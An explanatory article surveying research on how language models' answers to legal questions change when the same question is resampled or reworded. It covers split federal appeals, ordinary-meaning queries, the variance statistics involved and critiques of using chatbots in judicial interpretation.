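# Instability of language models' answers to legal questions under rephrasing and resampling

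## What it means for a legal answer to be stable

Lawyers now put legal questions to large language models. The American Bar Association points lawyers to the leading models for work such as brief writing, and scholars have proposed using models to help judges decide cases, or even to resolve disputes directly. When a user asks which side should win a lawsuit, a model typically returns several paragraphs of legal analysis and names a winner. If the user asks the same question again, the model sometimes names the other side.

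In one example, two law partners and the director of a recovery program used Colorado criminal justice records to find people facing traffic and alcohol charges, and mailed them advertisements. The state then passed a statute closing the records to anyone who meant to use them for direct solicitation. The advertisers declined to sign a statement that they would not do so, lost their access, and sued under the First and Fourteenth Amendments. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took this case from a real 1994 appeal that had divided the judges. They had it condensed to about 600 words with the names changed, and sent the identical text twenty times to each of three then-leading models. The answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o split twelve to eight, those from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 eleven to nine, and those from Google's Gemini 1.5 ten to ten.

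The opposed answers turned on one requirement. Under Supreme Court case law on commercial speech, a restriction must be no more extensive than the state's interest makes necessary. Runs that upheld the statute found this requirement met, and runs that favored the advertisers found it unmet. (A "run" is one sending of a question and the answer that comes back.)

### How a model arrives at an answer

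A model builds its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*, the model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. In their toy example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the candidates for the next word are "all" (0.44), "the" (0.33), "your" (0.15) and "that" (0.08). The program can always take the most probable word, which is called greedy decoding, or it can sample, which means choosing a word at random according to these probabilities. With sampling, about one run in three continues with "the".

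Temperature controls how much chance enters this choice. The program divides every score by the temperature T before converting it to a probability, so a word's probability is proportional to exp(score/T). At T = 1 the word "all" keeps its probability of 0.44. At T = 0.5 it rises to 0.59, and at T = 0.1 to 0.95. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which should produce the same string every time from the same text but often doesn't, perhaps because of tiny differences in how servers do the arithmetic. Anthropic's *Migration guide* says that temperature zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on its earlier models. All sixty runs of the Colorado question used temperature zero.

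Small random variations in wording matter more in a legal analysis than in a one-word reply, because each word the model writes influences the words that follow. Suppose that after "this restriction is" a model assigns a probability of 0.51 to "narrow" and 0.49 to "broader". If it writes "narrow", the analysis will probably go on to uphold the statute. If it writes "broader than necessary", the analysis will probably go on to strike the statute down. Because the two probabilities are so close, even a rounding difference could change which analysis the user receives.

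Reasoning models generate working text, often hidden from the user, before they answer. This means they make many more choices along the way, any of which can go differently on the next run. But the working text also gives them room to correct a bad start, so we cannot tell from first principles whether reasoning makes answers more or less stable.

Users of some reasoning models can't follow the common advice to "set the temperature to zero." According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, reasoning is always on in those models, and developers should leave the temperature setting out of their requests. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its cloud service, listed temperature as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models in mid-2025.

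Some studies skip the written answer and measure the first-token probability, the probability a model gives to "yes" or "no" as the first word of its answer. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the idea by asking whether "positive" or "negative" is the more likely next word after a sentence about liking Jackie Chan. A single reading can replace many runs. If "yes" has a probability of 0.7 and the model answers immediately, about 70 of 100 runs at T = 1 would open with "yes". But at T = 0 all 100 would open with "yes", at least in theory, so the 0.7 does not describe what a user at that setting would see. A single reading is even less useful for a reasoning model, because the probability of "yes" depends on the working that comes before it and changes from run to run. Microsoft also lists requests for word probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models.

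### Stability and flip rate

Resampling means sending a model the same text again and collecting a new answer. Rephrasing means changing the wording, format or order of a question without changing its legal content.

It is not always obvious whether changing a question's wording preserves its meaning. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on altered versions of standard exam-style questions, counts an alteration as meaning-preserving if it keeps the expected correct answer and removes no information needed to reach it. This definition works when there is an answer key, but a disputed appeal has none that everyone accepts. A single word can also decide a legal case. Replacing "necessary" with "reasonable" in the Colorado question would seem a harmless paraphrase to many readers, but it would give the state an easier test to pass.

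Stability is the share of repeated answers that match the most common answer. If 14 of 20 runs favor one party, stability is 70%. For a question with two possible answers, it ranges from 50% to 100%. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme call a model unstable on a question when its observed stability is below 100%, so one differing answer in 20 is enough.

Scores at both ends of this scale need careful interpretation. A model that returns the minority answer 5% of the time will still give the same answer in all twenty runs about 36% of the time, so a question that scores as perfectly stable may not be. A model that chooses between two answers with equal probability will have an average stability of about 59% over twenty runs, not 50%, because whichever answer appears more often counts as the most common one.

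The flip rate is the share of reruns or rewordings in which the bottom-line conclusion changes. It depends on what the new answers are compared with. If a model favors party 1 in 70% of runs, 30% of runs flip relative to its most common answer. Relative to a single earlier run, the expected flip rate is 42% (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), because the earlier run may itself have given the less common answer. So if a researcher runs each original question once and a reworded version once, and finds that 42% of the conclusions changed, the rewording may have had no effect, because rerunning the original questions could have changed just as many.

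### Variation between runs and variation between phrasings

Separating the effect of wording from the effect of chance requires several phrasings and several runs of each. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that choose the better of two responses, starts by contrasting two hypothetical models that each pick side A half the time. One picks at random on every run, whatever the wording. The other always gives the same answer to a given wording, but half of all wordings lead it to A and half to B. Resampling reveals the first model's randomness but makes the second look perfectly stable, and only rephrasing shows that the second model's answers depend on wording.

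A standard identity in statistics, the law of total variance, puts numbers on the contrast. Let Y be 1 when an answer favors party 1 and 0 when it favors party 2. If the chance of a 1 is p, the variance of Y is p(1 − p), which is zero when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at an even split. Then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | phrasing)] + Var(E[Y | phrasing])

The first term on the right is the variance between runs of one phrasing, averaged over the phrasings. The second is the variance of the phrasings' own averages. Here is an invented case with four equally common phrasings of one question:

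| Phrasing | Chance of an answer for party 1 (p) | Variance between runs, p(1 − p) | Squared distance of p from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.145 | 0.095 |

The total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, of which 0.145 (about 60%) comes from chance between runs and 0.095 (about 40%) from wording. Doubling a variance gives the rate of disagreement, so two answers to the same phrasing will conflict 29% of the time, and two answers to phrasings picked at random will conflict 48% of the time.

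The wording component makes prompt shopping possible, which means rewording a question until the model gives the answer one wants. A lawyer for party 1 who finds phrasing A can get a favorable answer nine times in ten, and an opponent who finds phrasing D can get the opposite answer just as often.

With too few runs, the two components can't be separated. Romanou and colleagues ran each altered question once, so they treat their figure for wording as an upper limit, since it includes whatever chance contributed. (Their main comparison uses the same identity to separate the difficulty of a question from the effect of its wording.) Even two runs per phrasing can mislead. The coin-flipping model, run twice on each of many phrasings, will favor A in both runs on about a quarter of them and in neither run on another quarter, and a naive calculation would give a wording variance of about 0.125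 when the true value is zero. Feng and colleagues correct for this by counting how often separate runs of the same phrasing agree. They also treat the order in which the two candidates appear as a separate component, much like the order in which a legal question presents the two parties' arguments.

Lowering the temperature reduces the variance between runs and can increase the variance between phrasings. Suppose two phrasings lean equally in opposite directions, so that at T = 1 party 1 wins 73% of runs on one and 27% on the other. At T = 0.2 the same scores give 99.3% and 0.7%. The variance between runs falls from 0.197 to 0.007, while the variance between phrasings rises from 0.053 to 0.243 and the total stays at 0.25. Feng and colleagues measured a shift in this direction in both of the models they tested at several temperatures. A user who reruns one question at a low temperature would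 see more consistent answers, but would not see that the answer now depends almost entirely on the phrasing.

### Stable answers and correct answers

Stability is different from accuracy, which is agreement with a correct answer or with whatever a researcher uses in its place, such as the party that won in court. The two constrain each other when a question has two possible answers and only one is right. A model with 70% stability on such a question is right in either 70% or 30% of its runs. At 100% stability, it is either always right or always wrong, and stability alone doesn't show which.

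A model can be consistently wrong. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports on three models that had to pick out genes meeting a statistical cutoff. Repeated queries typically returned identical lists, but some of those lists shared no genes with the output of DESeq2, the statistics program used as the reference. The task was not a legal one, but nothing about the pattern depends on biology.

Whether an unstable answer is also a bad one depends on whether the question is easy or hard. Competent judges would agree on an easy case but disagree on a hard one, such as an appeal decided two to one. The park rule "No vehicles in the park", which lawyers have argued over for decades and which the Congressional Research Service (2018) uses to introduce statutory interpretation, raises both kinds of case. A family car driven across the lawn is an easy case, while bicycles, baby strollers and drones are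 harder.

| | Same conclusion on every run | Conclusion varies between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions a competent judge could reach | Every run says the family car is banned | Runs divide over the Colorado records, as the judges did |
| At least some conclusions no competent judge could reach | Every run allows the car | Some runs ban the car and others allow it |

The upper right cell is the contested one. A legal expert compared pairs of opposed answers for Blair-Stanek and Van Durme and found no unsound analysis in any of them. Each answer might have passed as a reasonable judge's work, but the objection is that the losing party could have won by asking the model again.

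Stability also differs from stated confidence, which is the figure or phrase a model gives when a user asks how sure it is of a single answer. Stability describes how answers vary over many runs. A model could attach "95% certain" to an answer in favor of Colorado and then to its next answer, in favor of the advertisers.

Hallucination concerns the content of an answer. Mik (2024), in *Caveat Lector*, uses the term for text that reads fluently but is factually wrong, nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. A legal hallucination is a model's false statement about the law, such as an invented case or a misreported holding. An answer that names the right winner can contain one, and the same hallucination can recur word for word on every run. Mik adds that hallucination becomes difficult to identify when a question has several acceptable answers. The article quotes Chief Justice John Roberts,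 who contrasted legal decisions, which often involve gray areas, with line calls in tennis, which a machine can make because the ball either touched the line or did not. An invented case is false even when the legal question is a gray area, though a contestable reading of a real case may not be.

Many of the questions researchers ask models are about ordinary meaning, which is what a legal text would mean to an ordinary speaker of the language. American judges of all persuasions invoke this standard. *Ordinary Meaning and Plain Meaning* quotes an early version by Oliver Wendell Holmes, who asked in 1899 what the words would mean "in the mouth of a normal speaker of English". According to Mouritsen, in *Ordinary meaning in common law legal interpretation*, US courts still lack a shared understanding of the term, so researchers have no agreed benchmark for a model's answers.

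A precedent is a past decision that later courts must or should follow in like cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes precedent from analogy: a court follows a precedent because the two cases are the same, and an analogy because they are similar. Legal philosophers still debate when two cases count as the same. Resampling avoids this problem because the facts, parties and arguments are identical, but rephrasing partly reintroduces it.

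## Asking the identical question many times

The Colorado case is one of 500 questions that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme prepared to measure how often a model names different winners for the same text. All 500 come from the US federal Courts of Appeals, which sit one level below the Supreme Court and usually hear cases in panels of three judges. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used only cases in which one judge dissented.

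They left out opinions shorter than 10,000 characters, because split decisions of that length tend to depend on a simple procedural point, and opinions longer than 50,000, because those are hard to condense. They also left out lawsuits that reach federal court only because the parties come from different states, since those cases apply state law, which sometimes differs between states. Roughly 13,000 split decisions since 1950 meet these conditions, so anyone who wants a larger set could build one the same way.

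OpenAI's reasoning model o1 condensed each decision into five paragraphs, three on the facts and one for each side's best legal arguments. It was told to change the names, give the two sides equal strength and avoid hinting at how the court ruled. The new names matter because the original opinions were almost certainly in the models' training data. The questions average about 665 words and end with a request to think step by step about which party should prevail. Because the replies were often long, a second request asked the model to sum up by naming the winner.

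### The results on 500 split appeals

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme sent every question 20 times to each of three models, for a total of 10,000 calls per model. To make the answers as repeatable as the settings allowed, they ran all three models at temperature zero, gave GPT-4o a fixed random seed, and restricted Gemini to the most probable token at each step.

| Model | Unstable questions, of 500 | Share unstable | Chance that two runs conflict, averaged over all 500 | Runs that agree with the court |
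|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 53 | 10.6% | 1% to 6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 215 | 43.0% | 4% to 23% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 252 | 50.4% | 5% to 27% | 46.4% |

A question counts as unstable if even one of its 20 runs differs from the rest, so the chance that a second query to GPT-4o reverses the first is lower than its 43% share of unstable questions. The fourth column gives limits for that chance, which follow from the published counts. Twenty runs form 190 pairs. If one run differs from the other 19, 19 pairs conflict, or 10%. If the runs divide ten to ten, 100 pairs conflict, or 53%. Stable questions have no conflicting pairs, so the average for GPT-4o over all 500 questions must lie between 4% and 23%. It is probably in the lower part of that range, because a disproportionate number of GPT-4o's unstable questions fell just short of full stability. The same is true of Gemini but not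 of Claude.

The three models were mostly unstable on different questions. All three were unstable on 24 questions, about twice the 11.5 expected if instability in one model had nothing to do with instability in the others. But the correlations between the models' stability scores were low, between 0.12 and 0.18 on a scale where 1 means that the scores move in lockstep. They may be low partly because every question had split a panel, which left few easy cases to contrast with the hard ones, and a narrow range of difficulty lowers correlations. Still, a lawyer could not reliably use one model's instability to predict which questions will be unstable for another. The 24 shared questions came from many areas of law, with criminal cases the largest group at ten.

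Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also tested o1 itself, whose temperature OpenAI had fixed at 1. To save money, they used 50 questions, chosen to cover the whole range of GPT-4o's stability. o1 was unstable on 14 of them (28%, plus or minus 12 points). That is lower than GPT-4o's 43%, even though o1 was sampling at random and GPT-4o was not. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time. Perhaps longer reasoning leads to steadier conclusions, or perhaps OpenAI divides the computation differently for o1, which nobody outside the company could check. o1 may also have been more stable because it had written the questions.

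Agreement with the court was close to 50% for all three models. A good model should do slightly better, because the winning side probably had somewhat stronger arguments and because the decision moved the law in the winner's direction. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report that GPT-4o and Claude beat chance and that Gemini fell below it, with margins of error of about one point. That margin is right only if the 10,000 calls are independent, and the 20 calls on each question mostly repeat each other. Based on the 500 cases instead, the margin is closer to four points, and none of the three models is clearly distinguishable from chance.

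The models agreed with each other much more often, in 70% to 79% of comparisons. This could be because they were trained similarly, or because some of o1's summaries happened to favor one side. If the summaries were slanted, some of the measured stability comes from that slant, and a more balanced summary of the same appeal might produce more divided answers.

The summaries could also have the opposite effect, because they may have made some appeals look closer than they were in court. The judges had full briefs and the whole record, while the models had five paragraphs written under instructions to make both sides equally strong. The legal expert who found no unsound analysis among the opposed answers reported that the runs simply weighed the competing arguments or interests differently, as one would expect with a deliberately balanced question. The paper does not give the number of pairs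 the expert read.

Results on split appeals also don't show how often models give inconsistent answers to routine questions, which make up most legal work. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) adds that predicting a winner requires accounting for every issue in a case, and that nothing indicates the cases depended on the meaning of words. The results therefore don't transfer directly to a judge who asks a model what one term in a statute means. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

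### What twenty runs can miss

If a model gives the less common answer with probability q on each run, the chance that this answer never appears in n runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Probability of the minority answer (q) | Seen in 3 runs | Seen in 10 runs | Seen in 20 runs | Seen in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 18% | 63% |
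| 5% | 14% | 40% | 64% | 99% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 88% | over 99% |
| 30% | 66% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |

Asking a question 20 times will almost certainly reveal a 70-to-30 split between two answers, but will usually miss a minority answer that appears once in a hundred runs. Even 20 identical answers are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a minority answer in nearly 14% of runs, since 0.86 to the 20th power is about 0.05. The published counts of unstable questions are therefore minimums. The undercount is probably larger for GPT-4o and Gemini, because a model with many questions just below full stability is likely to have other unstable questions that happened to get the same answer all 20 times.

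The second calculation concerns two litigants with identical cases, each of whom gets one run. If the model favors the plaintiff with probability p, the litigants get different results with probability 2p(1 − p), which is the flip rate between two single runs. This rate is 42% at 70% stability, 18% at 90% and 9.5% at 95%. It is highest at 50% stability, where the litigants get different results half the time, as they would if each case were decided by coin toss, a method for which one Virginia judge lost his position.

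A model can therefore look fairly stable on a question and still treat people unequally at a rate that would be hard to defend. If 100 people brought the same claim to a model with 90% stability, about ten would get the opposite result from the rest for no reason connected to their cases. Taking the majority answer from many runs for each person would reduce that number but require more computation.

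### Why the answers differ at temperature zero

At temperature zero the program makes no random draw, so something else must differ between runs. This is clearest with Gemini, which was the least stable of the three models even though its setting left it only one token to choose from at each step. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme list several possible causes but cannot tell which ones are responsible, because the companies do not disclose how they run their models. The most likely explanation starts with rounding.

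Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum depends on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real machines keep more digits and make much smaller errors, but the order still affects the result.

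Calculating each token's score takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions. To save time, the processors split long sums into pieces, add the pieces in parallel and combine the partial totals. Companies group requests from different users into batches, and the software may split the sums differently for a batch of four than for a batch of forty. The last digits of a score can therefore depend on how many other users sent questions at the same moment. Batch-invariant computation, which keeps the order of the arithmetic fixed whatever the batch size, would remove this cause. A repeated request may also go to another server, whose chips or software round differently.

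Mixture-of-experts models can have another source of variation. In these models, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called "experts". If each expert can process only a limited number of tokens per batch, tokens from other users' requests can affect which experts process a given token. This can change the scores more than rounding does.

Most of these changes matter only when the top two tokens are almost tied, but a long answer has many places where that can happen. Suppose, for illustration, that one token in a thousand is close enough to flip between runs. An 800-token answer would then contain at least one flip about 55% of the time.

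Two runs that diverge may soon converge again. Miller's *Extraordinary Meaning*, a law journal note on a judge who consults chatbots, prints two answers that an OpenAI model gave at temperature zero to a question about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". They match word for word until one continues with "building terraces" and the other with "constructing water features", and then they end in nearly the same sentence. Differences like this one are harmless, unlike the difference between "narrow" and "broader" in the Colorado case.

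The size of the effect differs greatly between models, as a study outside law shows. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four models judge the quality of chatbot responses, rerunning each judgment ten times at temperature zero on a single cloud platform. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed 0.13% of its verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed between 5% and 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reversed 4.9% overall but about 40% on the items where its verdicts varied at all, so its instability was concentrated in close calls. Gemini's overall ranking of the best chatbots barely changed, because individual reversals average out over hundreds of items, but a litigant with a single case does not benefit from that averaging. Ayyagari offers rounding, expert routing and hardware as possible causes but does not test them separately.

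Both calculations above also assume that runs are independent draws, which would not be true if hardware or software changed between them. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports that in preliminary tests for a non-legal experiment, temperature-zero answers agreed within a day but shifted between days. In one case nine of ten runs gave the same verdicts, and six days later all three runs gave the opposite answer. If the minority answer had kept a one-in-ten chance, three in a row would happen once in a thousand tries. Two litigants who ask on the same afternoon may therefore be more likely to get the same answer than the formula predicts, and two who ask a week apart less likely. Twenty calls in one sitting could miss this variation completely.

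### Asking for a definition instead of a winner

Federal judge Kevin Newsom ran a small resampling test and was less troubled by the results. In *United States v. Deleon*, the Eleventh Circuit (2024) upheld a longer sentence for a man who had robbed a cashier at gunpoint. The sentencing guidelines allow the increase when a robber "physically restrained" a victim, and the court's earlier decisions counted pointing a gun at someone as restraint. Newsom agreed that those decisions bound the panel but thought they were wrong. He wrote a separate opinion, partly to discuss chatbots' answers about the phrase, which he had not found in any reputable dictionary.

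Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained", then asked Claude the same question twice. Claude's second answer was shorter and gave fewer examples, which he admits "rocked me back on my heels a little bit." So he asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the question ten times each, opening a new chat every time. This gave him 30 answers, in addition to the three earlier ones and another that a law clerk obtained at temperature zero.

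All 30 answers had what Newsom calls a "common core": physical restraint involves tangible force, applied either by direct contact with the body or through a device. ChatGPT and Claude referred to physical force, means or barriers in every answer. Gemini did so less consistently, but its examples, such as holding and tying, also implied physical force. The answers varied mostly in length and choice of examples. Newsom concludes that this variation is "a feature, not a bug". He explains that chatbots run with some randomness by default, and that people on the street, if asked what the phrase means, would also give answers that differ at the margins but share a core. He takes that core to be the ordinary meaning.

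This is a reasonable reply to someone who worries about differences in wording. It doesn't address the problem in the split appeals, because Newsom asked the models for a definition and not for a decision about who should win. He notes that other researchers have asked models to apply a term to the facts of a case and give a final decision, whereas he prefers to ask the kind of question he would take to a dictionary. Thirty similar definitions don't show whether 30 runs would agree that a cashier facing a gun was physically restrained. Judges disagree about that too. By Judge Robin Rosenbaum's count in another concurrence, at least five other federal appeals courts require more than a pointed gun and an order, and four others take the broader view.

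Small differences between definitions can matter in this kind of dispute. Miller noticed that four of Claude's ten answers listed blocking a person's path as a form of physical restraint. In one case Rosenbaum cites, a court upheld the longer sentence where robbers had pointed guns, told people not to move and blocked one victim's path. Any of those four answers would help a lawyer arguing for the longer sentence in such a case. If 40% of Claude's answers include the example, two judges who each ask once will get definitions that differ on this point 48% of the time.

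Miller thinks judges should look further into such details rather than dismiss them as noise, because a recurring example may reveal a part of the ordinary meaning that many people share. But Miller is wary of letting the model decide whether its definitions cover the case. In a test based on an earlier Newsom opinion, about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", ChatGPT wrote 20 definitions and judged that 13 of them covered the trampoline. Miller warns against treating the 13 as strong evidence, because the same prompt would probably lead to different conclusions a second time.

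### Extracting issues and applying a return policy

Repeated runs also diverge when a model only has to report what a court has already decided, rather than pick the winner of a disputed appeal. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, used a model to read Italian tax-court judgments and list the main legal issues each court had decided, with the sources that supported each ruling. They ran DeepSeek-V3 at temperature zero with a fixed seed.

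Piccioli and colleagues checked repeatability by running the same system twice on 50 judgments and having a tax-law expert match the issues from the two runs by content. The runs listed the same issues in 30 judgments and differed by at least one issue in the other 20. The first run found 78 issues and the second 83, with 63 in common. Piccioli and colleagues summarize the overlap with F1, which is twice the number of shared items divided by the total number in the two lists, and equals 100% when the lists are identical.

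| Comparison | Agreement on issues (F1) | Agreement on cited sources (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of the model | 78.3% | 73.2% |
| Two human experts | 88.1% | 97.1% |
| Model and a human expert | 72.7% to 83.6% | 73.8% to 74.8% |

The model's answers to the same question agreed with each other about as well as they agreed with the experts' answers. Much of the apparent difference between machine and human judgment may therefore come from the model's inconsistency.

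The comparison with the human pair is less secure. The experts' scores come from only 20 judgments, and the 95% interval for their agreement on issues is 79% to 98%, so the gap on issues could be small. The gap on cited sources is wider, but the experts had an easier task. Both experts listed sources for the same statement of an issue, while each run of the model wrote its own statement. A slightly different issue can call for different sources. The researchers also compared the runs before filtering out invented citations, which differ from run to run. Asking for the "main" issues also leaves room for judgment, even when the text contains the answer.

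Piccioli and colleagues drew the 50 judgments at random from a collection of 328,605, which they processed to support legal research. If 40% of the collection would yield a different set of issues on a second run, about 130,000 entries would change, although a sample of 50 makes this a rough estimate. They did not check whether the two runs recorded the same winner.

Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026), in *DRIP-R*, tested models on rules that readers can reasonably interpret in several ways. They used Amazon's return policy, which accepts most products in "original or unused condition" without defining the phrase. They wrote 40 return requests whose outcome depends on an unclear clause. The model under test acted as the service agent, and a second model played the customer with one of ten personalities. The agent chose among outcomes such as a full refund, a partial refund, a replacement,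 a refusal or a referral to a human.

They ran 98 of these scenarios three times on each of four models. Two runs of GPT-4.1 reached the same outcome 69.5% of the time. The figure was 46.7% for a Qwen model, 34.2% for GPT-5 and 28.6% for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. These numbers are not comparable with those for the split appeals, because a request has seven possible outcomes instead of two. Two outcomes drawn at random from the pooled results of all four models would match about 20% of the time, only modestly less often than two runs of gpt-oss-120b.

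Some of the variation came from the simulated customer rather than the service agent. Borkakoty and colleagues sampled from the models at a temperature of 0.7, and the customer phrased things differently each time, so the agent was not answering identical text. They acknowledge that separating the two sources would require replaying the same customer messages. Two human annotators who marked the plausible outcomes for ten of the requests also disagreed substantially, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the policy.

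Different models agreed even less often. All four reached the same outcome in 4.2% of scenarios, but four-way agreement is much harder to reach than agreement between two runs, so comparing pairs of models is fairer. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 matched in 21.1% of scenarios, less often than either matched itself. The outcome a customer received would therefore depend on the model as well as the run.

### Newer models

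The 500 questions and the code are public, but no one seems to have published a rerun on 2026 models. Newer models may not be more consistent. In the return-policy test, GPT-5 was about half as consistent as the older GPT-4.1, although the sampling and the changing customer messages make it hard to say why.

*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) provides the closest recent evidence on legal text. It tests how well models, including Anthropic's Sonnet and OpenAI's Astra, understand legal documents. Its 30 items have known correct labels, so the task differs from predicting the winner of a split appeal. Astra gave the same label on every request for 28 items, but six of those labels were wrong. Sonnet labeled 24 items correctly on every request, compared with 22 for Astra.

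A control experiment in the same study compared 12 repeats of one fixed request with 12 requests made up of four versions, each sent three times. Both used the same number of calls, so any extra disagreement should come from changing the request. The number of items with 12 correct labels fell by only one or two per model, which could be chance. But repeating one fixed request overstated Sonnet's consistency across versions, as the share of items on which it gave 12 identical labels fell by 20 percentage points (95% interval about 7 to 37) when the request varied.

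## Rewording questions about what a contract or statute means

The more cautious advocates of using chatbots in court would have judges ask a model what a disputed word or clause ordinarily means, and then decide the case themselves. A judge could phrase that question in many ways, and the answer is of little use if it depends on the phrasing.

### The proposal and the trampoline

Law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman made the best-known case for this practice in *Generative Interpretation* (2024). They argued that models could give courts cheap and fairly predictable evidence of ordinary meaning, and they tested the idea on litigated contracts. One, from the Famiglio case, was a prenuptial agreement that measured the length of the marriage up to the date a spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn her petition and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars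 depended on which filing counted. Arbel and Hoffman gave an OpenAI model the clause and asked which filing it referred to. At the point in its reply where it had to choose, the model assigned a probability of 94.72% to the word "second" and 0.68% to "first".

For another contract, they gave several models 20 wordings of a yes-or-no question about one clause and plotted the answers. The proposal therefore included a test of rewording from the start, but the test was weak because it collected only one answer per wording. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, in *Generative Misinterpretation*, compare each of those answers to a single toss of a weighted coin. The test could not separate the effect of wording from chance.

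Judge Newsom took up the idea in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024). The parties disputed whether a contractor's policy covering liability arising from "landscaping" applied to the allegedly negligent installation of an in-ground trampoline. The court resolved the case without deciding what the word meant, but Newsom discussed its meaning in a separate opinion. Dictionaries had not settled the matter, so he had a law clerk ask ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". He then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping, and both ChatGPT and Google's Bard answered yes.

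Newsom took these answers seriously mainly because models train on a large and varied body of text, from novels and dissertations to gossip and comment threads. He thought this would let them predict how ordinary people use words. If he is right, rewording a question without changing its meaning should not change the answer, because the public's usage doesn't depend on how the judge asks about it.

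### Rerunning the advocates' own examples

Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, tested this on the two phrases from Newsom's opinions, "landscaping" and "physically restrained". They red-teamed the questions, rewording them to try to get the opposite answer, and found that extremely subtle changes could be enough. They think a judge could make such changes without meaning to. Their deliberate search shows that these wordings exist, and a lawyer who wants a particular answer needs to find only one. It doesn't measure how common they are, which a judge writing a question in good faith would need to know.

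Grimmelmann and colleagues put Newsom's two questions to GPT-3.5 exactly as he had worded them. The model defined "landscaping" much as before but concluded that a trampoline typically would not count as landscaping. The researchers traced the reversal to the wording of the definition, since a chatbot's first answer becomes part of the text from which it produces its second. When the definition ended its list of examples with "or other elements" instead of "or other features", the ratio of "yes" to "no" on the trampoline rose by 71%. When the list contained two man-made features, such as fences and paths, the ratio rose by 40%. When the definition repeated the phrase "ordinary meaning", the ratio fell by 30%.

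A 71% increase in the ratio of "yes" to "no" is a smaller change in probability than it sounds. If "yes" starts out three times as likely as "no", the increase lowers the chance of "no" only from 25% to about 16%. Still, the finding complicates Newsom's later view that differences between definitions are harmless as long as the definitions share a core. No judge would distinguish a definition that ends in "other elements" from one that ends in "other features", but the probability of a "yes" for the trampoline depends partly on which one the model happens to write.

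Grimmelmann and colleagues also repeated the Famiglio question. The original model had favored "second" over "first" by more than a hundred to one. OpenAI had since withdrawn it, and under the same conditions its successor favored "first" by more than two to one. The result also depended on how the model began its sentence: "first" was twice as likely as "second" in "the ___ filing", but "second" was five times as likely as "first" in "the date of the ___ filing". A researcher who measured the probability in only one of these sentences would report a preference that does not hold in the other.

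One possible remedy is to offer the two answers as multiple-choice options, so that the model doesn't have to word its own answer. Grimmelmann and colleagues tried this with the options in both orders.

| Model | Choice when A is the first filing and B the second | Choice when A is the second filing and B the first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | A (91%) | A (91%) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | A (96%) | A (94%) |
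| Claude 3 Haiku | A (100%) | A (59%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | B (90%) | A (100%) |

Grimmelmann and colleagues tested eight model versions. Six of them, including the top three, favored the first option, A, whichever filing it stood for. The exceptions were Claude 3 Opus, the largest of the Claude 3 models, and an early version of GPT-3.5. Each chose the second filing in both orders.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o seemed less sensitive to the order of the options, but they often gave noncommittal answers, and how often they chose an option depended on the names. GPT-4 Turbo immediately chose the second filing 18% of the time when Jennie filed for divorce and Mark had to pay, and 49% of the time when the names were swapped. Most of the other responses were noncommittal rather than choices of the first filing, so swapping the names changed how often the model chose a filing more than which one it chose.

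A judge can also get a different result without changing a word of the question. Arbel and Hoffman examined a dispute over flood damage from Hurricane Katrina and asked whether "flood" in an insurance policy included floods with man-made causes. They used vectors, the lists of numbers that models use to represent text. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. They measured how close the vector for the policy's clause was to the vectors for various natural and man-made causes, and found the two kinds of cause mixed together. They took this as support for the view that a flood can have a man-made cause.

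Grimmelmann and colleagues repeated the measurement with the same models and terms, but varied two technical choices: the reference point for measuring similarity and the method of rescaling the results. Each had two reasonable settings, which gave four versions of the chart. One reproduced the original finding, one reversed it, one was inconclusive, and one failed Arbel and Hoffman's quality check, which used unrelated terms. The original article did not discuss either choice, so a judge reading the chart could not have known about them.

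All of these tests use a handful of questions, and companies have since replaced the models tested. The tests undermine the results that advocates had published, as intended, but they don't measure how often rewording changes the answer to a typical question.

### Two thousand paraphrases of five disputes

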